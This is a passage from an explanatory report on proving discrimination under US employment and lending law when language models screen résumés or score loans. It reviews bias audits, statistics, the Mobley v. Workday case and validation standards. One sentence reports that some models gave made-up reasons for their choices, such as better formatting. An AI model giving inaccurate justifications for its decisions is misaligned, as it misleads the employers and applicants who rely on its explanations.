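where $v$ is the original representation and $v'$ the edited one. This left gaps of less than 2.5 points in every test. Unlike the similar method in Cook and Kazinnik's lending study, it treats all applicants the same way and doesn't require the employer to know anyone's race. It does require access to the model's internals, and it lowered one model's score on a general knowledge test by 3.7 points.

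The wording of a job advertisement can also change the scores. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, of the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, asked six small open models to rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate. They stated the candidate's race outright and wrote each advertisement in two styles, one welcoming people from underrepresented backgrounds and the other asking for "seamless cultural fit" and professional polish.

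| Candidate | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the "cultural fit" wording as penalizing candidates who are not white, because those candidates' scores fell furthest. But white candidates had the lowest average under both styles, so this wording mostly removed an advantage that the inclusive wording had given everyone else. The results for sex are similar. Women scored higher than men for jobs advertised in cooperative language (7.53 against 7.11) and slightly lower for jobs advertised in competitive language (6.72 against 6.85).

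Explicit labels probably exaggerate these effects, as they did in the mortgage experiments. Even so, a model may treat groups equally for one job advertisement but not for another, so employers should test it with their own advertisements.

### Résumés without names

If an employer removes names from résumés before a model reads them, the scores can change in unexpected ways. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies and found that one Gemini model scored a weak résumé lower when it had a name, whether the name was black, Hispanic or white. An ordinary paired test could miss this because it compares names only with each other.

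A résumé without a name can still contain clues to ethnicity and sex. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 versions with different languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Models inferred ethnicity almost perfectly, scoring between 0.93 and 1.00 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. Languages such as Mandarin or Tamil were enough on their own. Sex was harder to infer, and the clues to it came mostly from activities and hobbies.

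The 18 models then compared and scored the résumés. Résumés suggesting Chinese men did best most often, and those suggesting Indian or Malay women tended to do worst. The average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups was six or seven percentage points. About three-quarters of Singapore's population is Chinese, so the models favoured the local majority. The preference for minority candidates in US tests evidently does not extend to every country.

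All four models that Tan and colleagues checked chose the Chinese version most often even when the stated language was the only difference, although none of the jobs required a language. Differences in hobbies therefore can't explain this result. Hobbies can indicate skills, and an employer might reasonably value a robotics club.

Removing languages from a résumé does not reliably hide an applicant's background. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney that all listed only English. Nine open models still identified the intended background 76% of the time from descriptions of community work and interests. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but when the clues were faint, accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% across models.

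Recognizing an applicant's background did not noticeably affect the models' decisions. Average suitability scores for minority and Anglo-Australian candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. But most models shortlisted everyone, so the shortlisting test was unlikely to reveal a bias.

Chen and Xiao also found that the disparity depended on whether the models could declare a tie. When the models had to choose between two résumés, the adverse impact ratio against Anglo candidates was 0.39, but the models were mostly picking whichever résumé came first. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time, and the disparity vanished. Banning ties can't explain the gaps in Singapore, because Tan and colleagues allowed them. The two studies used different models and clues, and either could account for their different results.

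College names on résumés can affect how language models judge candidates in the United States. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to résumés without names, and the models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, two historically black colleges, over those of Georgetown and Emory. Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday, went to Morehouse.

Few tests cover age or disability. One exception is *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), by staff at the employment agency ManpowerGroup, who added signals of age, disability and other traits to synthetic résumés. The changes in match scores stayed within the limits they set, but some measures of ranking gave borderline results, including one for résumés with no added signal. The test used only 100 base candidates and five jobs, so it mainly demonstrates a method.

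### Do recruiters correct a biased recommendation?

Many employers use these tools only for advice. In a 2024 survey by the website Resume Builder, 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites that figure and tests whether human review removes bias. The 528 participants were given sets of five résumés from similarly qualified men and had four minutes to choose three for interview. Each participant completed one round without recommendations, one with neutral recommendations, and two with recommendations that the researchers had designed to favour one racial group.

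Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, people chose white and other candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, whichever it was, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Hiring experience did not prevent this, and even people who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes followed them. Taking a test of unconscious associations first, as some workplace bias training requires, made people up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job.

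The simulated bias was much stronger than the gaps found in recent audits. In the most extreme version, every recommended candidate came from the favoured group. The moderate version was based on embedding models like those in Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 study, and favoured white candidates 61% to 84% of the time. The experiment shows that people tend to copy a model's preferences, but it doesn't show how a gap of one or two points would affect hiring.

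*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters' own searches of a CV database with automatic matching on a real recruitment platform. It found that the recruiters' lists were fairer to men and women, and that the results were fairer the more the recruiters deliberated. This fits the laboratory experiment, in which people chose evenly until they saw a biased recommendation. An employer could ask recruiters to make their own choices before showing them the model's, although neither study tested that arrangement.

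## Can these tests prove disparate impact?

Paired tests, which supply most of the evidence in the last two sections, can't prove disparate impact on their own. A paired test shows whether a model treats a file differently when a name or another signal of group membership changes. A disparate impact claim concerns how real applicants fared, and applicants from different groups also differ in work history, debt and schooling. Because of these differences, a model can have a large disparate impact even if it passes a paired test. It can also fail the test and have almost no disparate impact.

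### Two models with different problems

Suppose an employer uses a language model to recommend applicants for interview, and the model's answers never depend on an applicant's name. The model recommends 60% of applicants with an unbroken work history and 20% of those with a career gap. Career gaps are more common in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, no career gap | 450 of 750 (60%) | 270 of 450 (60%) |
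| Recommended, career gap | 50 of 250 (20%) | 110 of 550 (20%) |
| Recommended, everyone | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 380 of 1,000 (38%) |

The adverse impact ratio is 0.76 and z is 5.4, so group B has a strong start to a disparate impact case. A paired test on names would find nothing. The 12-point disparity is the product of a difference between the groups and the model's penalty for career gaps:

$$(0.55 - 0.25) \times (0.60 - 0.20) = 0.12.$$

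A paired test can measure the penalty for a career gap if the tester adds a gap to each résumé instead of changing the name. But only records of real applicants can show how common career gaps are in each group.

A second model recommends 60% of applicants with white names and 58% of otherwise identical applicants with black names. If real applicants follow the same pattern, the ratio is 0.97, which passes the four-fifths rule. With 1,000 applicants in each group, z would be only 0.9. The difference would need about 4,650 applicants in each group to be statistically significant.

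A paired test needs far fewer files because it compares each file with itself. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 résumés under both a white-sounding and a black-sounding name, and 30 succeed only under the white-sounding name and 10 only under the black-sounding one. McNemar's test gives a statistic of 9.0, above the threshold of 3.84. This is good evidence that the model responds to race, but such a response is closer to disparate treatment than to disparate impact.

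Applicants screened by the second model might still have a disparate impact claim if there were enough of them. With 10,000 in each group, z would be 2.9, and the court in *Jones v. City of Boston* accepted a statistically significant difference without requiring a large one. The employer would reply that a difference of two percentage points doesn't matter in practice, and other courts may accept that argument.

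Experiments suggest that the first model's problem may be the more common one. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) gave 11 language models short case descriptions and changed one supposedly irrelevant detail at a time. Changing the prestige of a credential altered 10.9% of hiring decisions, while changing names or stated race altered less than 5% of decisions in every field they tested. A preference for prestigious credentials is neutral on its face, but it harms any group that holds fewer of them.

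Barach found a related limit when testing a conventional scoring system, rather than a language model, on census records. The method sets each person's protected traits and close proxies to the values of the favoured group, then recalculates the score. Correcting the decisions that changed narrowed the disparity but did not eliminate it, because features that Barach had classed as merit, including education and weekly working hours, still correlated with the protected traits.

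### Which practice caused the disparity?

A Title VII plaintiff must identify a particular practice. When a language model screens applicants, that practice could be the base model, the prompt, the vendor's configuration or the way recruiters use the output.

| Possible practice | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Base model | Run the same files and prompt through another model |
| Prompt, including the job advertisement | Run the same files through the same model with other instructions |
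| Vendor's configuration, such as the score needed for a "good" rating | Apply other settings to the same scores |
| Recruiters' use of the output | Compare each group's recommendation rate with its interview rate |

Derek Mobley's first complaint against Workday had this problem. According to Proskauer, the court found it unclear in January 2024 "what or whose specific use of the tools is allegedly discriminatory". In July, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports, the court accepted that his amended complaint identified a specific practice.

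Judge Lin's reasoning in July offers plaintiffs a way to avoid dividing the system into parts. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), she wrote that courts look at the function an employer delegates, regardless of how the delegate carries it out. One of her examples was a 1982 case in which an outside benefits administrator used mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. The court in that case did not consider whether people or software did the calculations. Lin was deciding who can be liable rather than what counts as a practice, but a plaintiff could argue by analogy that the whole screening process is the practice.

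A plaintiff could also invoke Title VII's exception for elements that "are not capable of separation for analysis", in the EEOC's text of the statute, by arguing that a prompt and a model produce recommendations only together. The employer would answer that researchers routinely change one and hold the other fixed. Karvonen and Marks did this by varying the description of the employer, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi by varying the wording of job advertisements.

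The employer is technically correct, but assumes that the plaintiff can run the comparison too. If the vendor has retired the model or won't provide access, the plaintiff can't separate the model from the prompt. No court seems to have decided whether that satisfies the exception. Mortgage applicants can't rely on the exception either way, because it is in Title VII, not the Fair Housing Act.

Proving disparate impact is more complicated if recruiters' final choices cancel out the model's disparity. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), black candidates for promotion passed a written test at about 68% of the white candidates' rate, but the employer then promoted a larger share of the black candidates than of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this final result was no defence, because the test had kept individual black candidates from competing for promotion. A plaintiff could use *Teal*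 against a model that decides which files recruiters read, but the case would be much less useful if the recruiters read every file and ignored the model.

### Repeating the result

A model in a paired test may give a different answer when it is run again on the same input. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a medical study in which one AI agent chose a different action in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. A single résumé that fails under one name and succeeds under another is therefore very weak evidence.

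Basu and Chakraborty measured this noise by making trivial edits, such as replacing "significant" with "substantial". These edits changed about 5% of decisions, while changing a name or race altered only 2.2% on average, so they treat the effect as within the noise. A defendant would make the same argument, but it ignores which group the changes favour. Random changes should favour each group about equally often, so changes that mostly favour one group suggest bias.

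Suppose the second model were less consistent, so that 100 of the 1,000 résumés got different answers under the two names, 60 favouring the white name and 40 the black one. The gap would still be two points, but McNemar's test statistic would be only 3.6, just short of significance. With 3,000 résumés and the same proportions, it would be 11.6. Inconsistency in a model means a plaintiff needs to test more résumés, but it doesn't make proof impossible.

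The problem is harder if the vendor has replaced the model by the time an applicant sues, which may be a year after the rejection. Results from the new version may be weak evidence of how the old one behaved. In the pain study, the same reference patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. For the same reason, a vendor's old audit may be weak evidence of how its current model behaves.

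A disparate impact claim can partly avoid this problem because it can start from decisions already made. If the employer stored each recommendation, a plaintiff can calculate the adverse impact ratio even if the model no longer exists. The plaintiff needs to rerun the model only to find out why the groups had different results.

Existing rules require some of these records to be kept. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications, and other recorded information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months. This seems to cover a language model's score or summary, but not continued access to the model. If a party to a federal lawsuit loses electronic records it should have kept, the judge can order a remedy, but can tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them.

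### How much depends on the signal and the wording?

Most paired tests use one kind of signal and treat it as a stand-in for race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, checked this assumption with 14.8 million prompts. They asked GPT-5.2 and two small open models for advice on health, salaries and employment law. The correct answer never depended on the user's race or sex. They signalled race in four ways:

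- a first name
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group
- a direct statement of the user's race
- African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many black Americans speak.

In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals of race produced clearly different results, one suggesting that the model favoured black users and another that it favoured white users. An auditor who used only one signal would have contradicted the majority of signals 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for sex. The majority may be wrong, so these figures measure disagreement rather than error. The prompts asked for advice, and the rates could differ for lending or hiring decisions.

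When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified black users 99% of the time from a direct statement, but only 9% to 36% of the time from a name, depending on the list of names. A test that finds no gap between names may therefore have used names from which the model rarely inferred race.

OLMo-2, one of the small models, never inferred that a user who wrote in the dialect was black, yet the dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. It seems to have reacted to the language itself. This would be hard to use as evidence of disparate treatment, but it suits a disparate impact claim, because marking down a dialect is a facially neutral practice that can harm black applicants. The plaintiff would still have to show how many real applicants write to lenders in that dialect.

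Names cause a similar dispute because a name rarely signals a single attribute, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out. A lender could argue that its model reacted to the social class a name suggests, not to race. A plaintiff could answer by testing many names of each kind. The lender's argument doesn't help it much in a disparate impact case, because penalising signs of social class could itself be the practice that harms black applicants.

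Both sides can also argue about the wording of the prompt. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites research showing that models' outputs depend on a prompt's wording and format. Vohra and Ravikiran, however, found that rewording their hiring instructions had almost no effect on the racial gap. At first, rewording seemed to put black candidates 0.32 points behind on a five-point scale, but the applications differed between racial groups. When the groups had the same applications, the effect was 0.01 points. An expert witness who made the same mistake could report a disparity that the model did not produce.

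Vendors can also choose a test that makes their model look less biased. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten testing tools on ten models. The tools detected bias but generally differed on which models were most biased. Their rankings matched more than chance would predict only for age, and that result did not hold under a stricter analysis.

These disagreements matter less if the tester uses the employer's own prompt and the signals that appear in real applications. A court has to decide how one system affected one pool of applicants, so it doesn't need a result that holds for every wording.

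### Does a reaction to names show intent?

A plaintiff could instead present a gap between names as evidence of disparate treatment. A disparate treatment claim requires intent, which is hard to prove if nobody told the model to consider race. When Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, she said he could ask to restore them if evidence of intent emerged, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024).

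Under Title VII, race only has to be "a motivating factor" in an employment practice, even if other factors contributed. A plaintiff could argue that race changed the model's recommendation and that the employer adopted the recommendation as its own. The employer would reply that only people have motives, and that nobody at the company was motivated by race. If the employer didn't know about the gap, its argument is probably stronger under current law.

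The plaintiff's case is stronger once the employer knows about the gap. In *Feeney*, the state won even though it knew that its neutral preference for veterans would harm women. But a model that reacts to names is not applying a neutral criterion. An employer that knows this and keeps using the model knows that some applicants will lose out because of their names, and a court could treat that as a decision to accept a racial criterion. A plaintiff could make the same argument against a lender under the ECOA, although the Justice Department would still ask whether race was a conscious factor in the lender's decision.

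The defendant's best answer is evidence that it tried to fix the problem. It could also argue that an average gap of two points doesn't identify who lost a job or a loan because of their name. Whether the claim is for disparate impact or intentional discrimination matters much to employers, because business necessity is a defence to the first under Title VII but not to the second.

A company's knowledge of possible disparities may be easier to prove than its motive. In May 2026 Laurel Beeler, the magistrate judge in *Mobley*, ordered Workday to hand over reports on its own workforce that it had prepared for the EEOC and for the federal office that oversees government contractors. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, says she considered the reports relevant to what Workday knew about possible disparities because the company uses the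 same AI tools to hire its own staff.

### Bias that stays inside the model

Some models encode information about race internally but treat applicants equally, as Tripathy and Buckmann found in mortgage decisions. Applicants' names also did not affect how strongly their main model favoured approval, so the equal approval rates were not masking an effect too small to change decisions.

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) similarly found that race, gender and social class changed several open models' internal estimates of a user's expertise, even where the models' outputs showed no disparity. Artificially changing those estimates could alter the models' behaviour, including in a hiring task.

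This evidence can't prove disparate impact without a disparity in outcomes. A Title VII claim requires a practice that causes harm, and an internal trace that never affects a decision doesn't cause any. A defendant could also argue that any model able to read names will process different names differently.

Internal evidence is more useful when a disparity exists. A plaintiff might use it to explain how a résumé's wording led to a lower score, or to persuade a judge that a test on 50 names that found no disparity isn't enough. Even then, the plaintiff would have to show that the trace affected ordinary applications, not just those that researchers had altered.

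### Who can get the logs and applicant data?

The *Mobley* plaintiffs have been trying for more than a year to obtain the evidence a disparate impact case needs. They first asked for data on the group membership of the people in Workday's bias evaluations. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and Beeler accepted this in May 2025. Houston Harbaugh explains that the privilege she later recognised for Workday's bias tests covers the underlying data and testing code as well as the results.

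Beeler refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data because contracts give the customers ownership of it, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). A plaintiff would therefore need to collect records from many employers to analyse the tool as a whole.

Attorney-client privilege covers Workday's tests, but it doesn't normally cover the recommendations the software produces in everyday business. Plaintiffs can still demand those recommendations from employers, which may find it harder than Workday to deny that they control them. Federal procedure also lets a party ask to test or sample electronic information that its opponent controls, so plaintiffs could ask to run their own files through the tool. A vendor would probably object that this exposes trade secrets, and a judge could respond by allowing only an independent expert to run the test.

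Loan applicants start with even less evidence. Public mortgage records don't show whether the lender used a language model to review an application, and for most other loans, even the lender can only estimate its applicants' race.

### What one lender's own records revealed

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) show in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* how much more researchers can learn with a lender's internal data. A large US online lending platform gave them data on 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, including interest rates, repayments and every variable in its risk model. The platform used conventional machine learning, not a language model, and made its decisions without human involvement. It estimated race from names and addresses, and sex from first names.

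Coots and colleagues compared the lender's annual internal rate of return on loans to each group. This measure accounts for the size and timing of repayments. For example, a lender that advances $1,000 and receives $1,083 a year later earns 8.3%. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. A higher return from one group suggests that the lender charged its members too much for the risk they posed.

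| Borrowers | Annual return |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues built a substitute from the same variables. This substitute overestimated how often women would default and underestimated how often black borrowers would. Likewise, among the actual loans at any given interest rate, women defaulted less often than men, and black borrowers more often than white ones. Women therefore paid too much relative to their risk, while black borrowers received relatively favourable prices.

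A paired test would have missed these errors. The platform's model excluded race and sex, so changing an applicant's name would have left the price the same. A simple comparison of interest rates could also mislead, because it would mix the lender's errors with real differences in risk.

Coots and colleagues also tested other explanations for the lower returns on loans to men and black borrowers. The lender demanded higher returns on riskier loans, and both groups were relatively risky, so their loans should have earned more. Differences in how borrowers shop for loans didn't explain the lower returns either.

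Adding race and sex to the substitute model corrected its errors, but a lender that did this would commit disparate treatment. The change would also have lowered black applicants' approval rate by 3 percentage points and raised black borrowers' average interest rate by 0.8 points. Correcting a model's errors therefore doesn't always reduce the disparity that an adverse impact ratio measures.

The profit test combines the first two steps of a disparate impact case because Coots and colleagues account for risk from the start. Their result for women is therefore stronger evidence than a raw price gap, but a lender could still dispute whether it satisfies the first step.

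The test also excludes applicants the lender refused, since they have no repayments to measure. A lender could reject qualified minority applicants at random, price the remaining loans fairly and still pass. Employers face the same limit, because they can observe job performance only for people they hired.

### Records and tests that would make proof possible

A plaintiff or regulator would need the following evidence about a language model.

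| Record or test | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Each application as the model received it, the output and the final decision | The size of the disparity at each stage |
| The model version, prompt and settings behind each output | Which system produced the disparity |
| Applicants' race, sex and age, stored where the model can't read them | The group each applicant belongs to |
| Repeated runs on unchanged files | How often answers change at random |
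| Runs on real files with a suspected criterion removed | Whether that criterion causes the disparity |
| Runs on real files with names, dialect or other signals changed | Whether the model also reacts to group membership |
| Later repayment or job performance | Whether the model's predictions were accurate for each group |

Paired tests bear most directly on the legal claim when they remove the suspected criterion. For the model that penalises career gaps, an expert could hide the gaps in all 2,000 real résumés and run them again. If the model then recommended 60% of both groups, the penalty would explain the entire 12-point disparity. If it recommended 60% of group A and 52% of group B, eight points of the disparity would have another cause. The expert would have to edit the résumés carefully, since missing dates could also affect the scores.

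The expert should also check that the method can detect a disparity of known size. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial penalties to some of their data before analysing it. They estimated a penalty of 0.50 at 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish a penalty of 0.10 from zero. Without this check, a defendant's finding of no disparity may only mean that it tested too few files to detect one.

Proof would be easier if the language model only extracted facts and a written rule made the decision, because a penalty for career gaps would then appear in the rule. When Basu and Chakraborty separated the two steps, irrelevant changes altered fewer decisions for seven of nine models. For GPT-5.2, the share of decisions altered rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because it extracted facts inconsistently. An employer that uses this design should therefore store the extracted facts with the original résumés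 so that an expert can compare them.

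## What justifies a disparity, and what is a fairer alternative?

Once an applicant has shown a disparity, the case depends on the firm's justification and on whether a fairer alternative exists. A practice that relies on a language model is harder to justify because the firm usually didn't build the model. Fairer alternatives are also easier to find, since writing a new prompt costs far less than building a new scorecard.

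### How an employer validates a screening tool

The 1978 Uniform Guidelines recognise three ways to show that a selection tool is valid. The table applies them to a bank that hires tellers.

| Type of validity | What the employer must show | Example | Problem for a language model that rates résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The tool samples the work itself | Applicants count cash and balance a till | Rating a résumé samples none of the work |
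| Criterion | People with higher scores do the job better | Tellers with higher scores make fewer errors | The bank needs performance records for people rated by the same model version |
| Construct | The tool measures a trait that the job requires | A test measures carefulness, and careful tellers make fewer errors | A rating such as "strong candidate" may not measure any single trait |

Criterion validity suits a model that produces ratings. The employer calculates the correlation, $r$, between the ratings and later performance of $n$ employees, then checks whether chance could explain it:

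$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}.$$

If the correlation is 0.15, a sample of 200 tellers gives a $t$ of 2.1, which is just statistically significant, while a sample of 50 gives a $t$ of about 1, which is not. Either way, the ratings would account for only about 2% of the variation in performance ($r^2$). The Guidelines set no minimum correlation, so a court would have to decide whether a correlation this weak justifies a large disparity.

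The employer also needs a sound measure of performance. In *Albemarle*, the paper company compared test scores with supervisors' rankings of its workers. The Supreme Court rejected the study partly because nobody could tell what standards the supervisors had applied. An employer has the same problem if it validates a language model by showing that the model's outputs match recruiters' judgments, and if the recruiters are biased, a model that shares their bias will look accurate.

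A vendor's assurances don't count as validation. Under the Guidelines, an employer can't rely on a tool's reputation, its promotional literature or the number of employers that use it. An employer may use a validation study done elsewhere if the jobs are similar enough, but a study of one model and prompt is weak evidence about another.

The law firm Seyfarth says the EEOC has given little explanation for its planned repeal of these standards. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's lenient reading of business necessity, an employer could probably defend almost any model that considers qualifications. By contrast, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. Title VII's phrase "job related for the position in question" fits Burrows's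 reading better, because it ties the justification to a particular job. AGG's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate-Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* advises employers to keep documenting business necessity.

### How a lender shows that a model predicts default

Under Regulation B, a credit scoring system is statistically sound only if its developer compares creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, validates the system by accepted statistical methods, and revalidates it periodically. A lender may use a system that someone else built, but must validate it on its own borrowers once it has enough of them.

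Two common measures show how well a score separates borrowers who default from those who repay. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (KS) is the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions:

$$KS = \max_s \left|F_{\text{default}}(s) - F_{\text{repaid}}(s)\right|,$$

where $F(s)$ is the share of a group that scores $s$ or less. If 65% of defaulters but only 20% of repayers score 600 or less, and no other score gives a wider gap, KS is 0.45. The other measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter. Guessing gives 0.5.

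A lender can calculate both for a language model that scores past applications, but the results may make the model look better than it is. If its training text includes news from after the loans were made, its scores may reflect which large employers later closed and which towns lost jobs. A trial on new applications avoids this, though the lender must wait for borrowers to repay or default.

A model's good overall prediction doesn't justify every criterion it uses. For example, a lender's model might mark down clumsy English. If KS is 0.45 whether the model uses the applicants' prose or only dates and amounts, the lender has no business reason to score the prose. If KS falls to 0.44 without the prose, the lender has a reason, but a small one. In interviews by Black and colleagues, one participant recalled model builders who insisted that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Some lenders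 also measured plain accuracy, while others forecast the dollars they would lose.

### Can language models tell who is better qualified?

An employer with no performance records can at least check whether a model recognises the better of two candidates. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used 186 job advertisements to build a test with known answers. For each job they generated a résumé that met every stated requirement. They made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones. Nine models compared the résumés in pairs and could decline to choose.

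| Model | Chose the better candidate, one qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

The ranges reflect two sets of résumés, one generated by Claude and one by Gemini. Most errors were refusals to choose, except with Llama 3.1 8B, which picked the weaker candidate in 65% of its errors. On anonymised real résumés from Reddit, the models chose correctly nine percentage points less often on average.

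Castleman and colleagues also paired equally qualified candidates who differed in race or sex, so the right answer was to decline to choose between them. For software engineering jobs, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro declined at least 98% of the time, but Gemma 3 12B declined 37% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 18%. Some models gave made-up reasons for their choice, such as better formatting. When they had to choose, the models selected white men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

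The first measure in Castleman and colleagues' study, which they call "criterion validity", shows whether a model follows the job advertisement. The Guidelines use the term differently, and the measure doesn't test whether the advertised qualifications predict performance. A model that perfectly enforced Duke Power's diploma requirement would score 100%, so an employer with a good result must still justify its requirements. A bad result is more useful to a plaintiff, because an employer would struggle to call ratings job-related if the model often misses the better candidate. The nine models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better.

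### How much of a gap comes from qualifications?

Paired tests can't check whether a disparity only reflects differences in education and experience, as an employer may argue. For PopResume, Yu and colleagues instead generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations. They used US survey data so that education, experience, names and home states varied with race, sex and age roughly as they do among real workers. Eight models, four reading text and four reading images, scored the résumés from 0 to 100.

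Yu and colleagues then estimated three parts of each gap in scores:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + \text{effect through qualifications} + \text{effect through proxies}.$$

Suppose men score one point higher than women on average. Differences in qualifications might add four points to the gap, while names and addresses might subtract one and a direct reaction to the applicant's sex might subtract two. An auditor who measured only the one-point gap would miss these three separate effects.

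The study covered 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected trait.

- In 53, significant effects ran through both qualifications and proxies.
- In six, the gap ran through qualifications alone, the pattern that is easiest for an employer to defend.
- In another six, it ran through proxies alone.
- In a further six, direct and indirect effects cancelled out and left no significant total gap.

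Of the 80 combinations without a photograph, 49 showed a direct effect even though the résumés never stated the applicant's race or sex. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred these traits from details such as names. But they grouped variables with many values into broader categories, so part of the "direct" effect may be an effect of names that those categories didn't capture. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in eight of 20 comparisons. Yu and colleagues haven't yet checked their method on a model with a known bias, and an opposing expert would certainly point that out.

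### Why equally accurate models can differ in disparity

Two models can be equally accurate even if their mistakes fall on different groups. For example, one might wrongly refuse 30 reliable borrowers from the comparison group, while the other wrongly refuses 30 from the protected group. Many combinations of inputs and training settings produce models with nearly the same accuracy but somewhat different mistakes. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

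Suppose a lender tests five scoring models on 1,400 past borrowers, 1,000 from the comparison group and 400 from the protected group. A model's accuracy is the share of borrowers it correctly classifies as having repaid or defaulted.

| Model | Accuracy | Comparison group approved | Protected group approved | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (in use) | 80.0% | 60% | 46% | 0.77 |
| B | 79.9% | 59% | 50% | 0.85 |
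| C | 79.1% | 58% | 52% | 0.90 |
| D | 76.4% | 57% | 55% | 0.96 |
| E | 80.3% | 61% | 45% | 0.74 |

A lender that looks only at accuracy will choose E, which has the worst ratio. A lender that accepts no loss of accuracy will also reject B, although B misclassifies only two more borrowers than A, which could easily be due to chance. A tolerance of one percentage point, similar to what some lenders allow, makes both B and C acceptable. D misclassifies 50 more borrowers than A, so the lender has a serious argument that D is not equally effective.

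If a lender searches a thousand candidate models for the fairest one, the winner may look fairest partly by chance, so the lender should confirm the result on new data. A change that helps one group can also hurt another. One engineer told Black and colleagues that fair-lending teams work with a "2 by 7 matrix" of groups.

### Estimating what the firm could have achieved

Under Title VII, the plaintiff has to prove that a fairer alternative exists, usually without the firm's data or computing power. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this without training a full-size model.

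Their method estimates a frontier, the lowest prediction error a model can achieve at each size of disparity. If the firm's model is far from the frontier, a model with the same error and a smaller disparity should exist. Finding the frontier normally means training many models as large as the disputed one. Cen and colleagues derived a formula that lets a plaintiff train small models and extrapolate. In simplified form,

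$$\text{error}(\Delta) \approx C_1 + \frac{C_2}{N^{C_3}} + \frac{C_2}{D^{C_4}} + g(\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between two groups' average predicted chances of approval, $N$ is the size of the model and $D$ is the amount of training data. The function $g$, which contains three more constants, sets the shape of the frontier. A larger model or more data lowers the whole curve without changing its shape.

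The plaintiff trains small models with different penalties for disparity, fits the seven constants to the results, and enters the size of the firm's model and training data into the fitted formula. Seven small models could be enough. Suppose the firm's model has a gap of 14 percentage points, and the extrapolated curve has the same error at a gap of six points. The plaintiff can then argue that eight points were avoidable.

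The firm would have to disclose the approximate size of its model and training set, and a small sample of its data. Cen and colleagues consider this a modest request compared with access to the model. They acknowledge that a court may want to see an actual alternative, but think the estimate could at least support a request for more evidence.

So far the evidence for the formula comes from simulations. Cen and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial people with 20 characteristics each and trained models of several sizes. The formula fitted the results well with several different sets of constants, so two experts could extrapolate different frontiers from the same data.

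The method also works poorly for an employer that writes a prompt for a general-purpose model. The vendor may keep the model's size secret, and most of the model's training text has nothing to do with hiring. The employer could not have trained a fairer version, so its realistic alternatives are those it could have tried with the tools it had.

### Alternatives for a firm that uses a language model

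| Alternative | Evidence of a smaller disparity | Evidence that it works as well |
|---|---|---|
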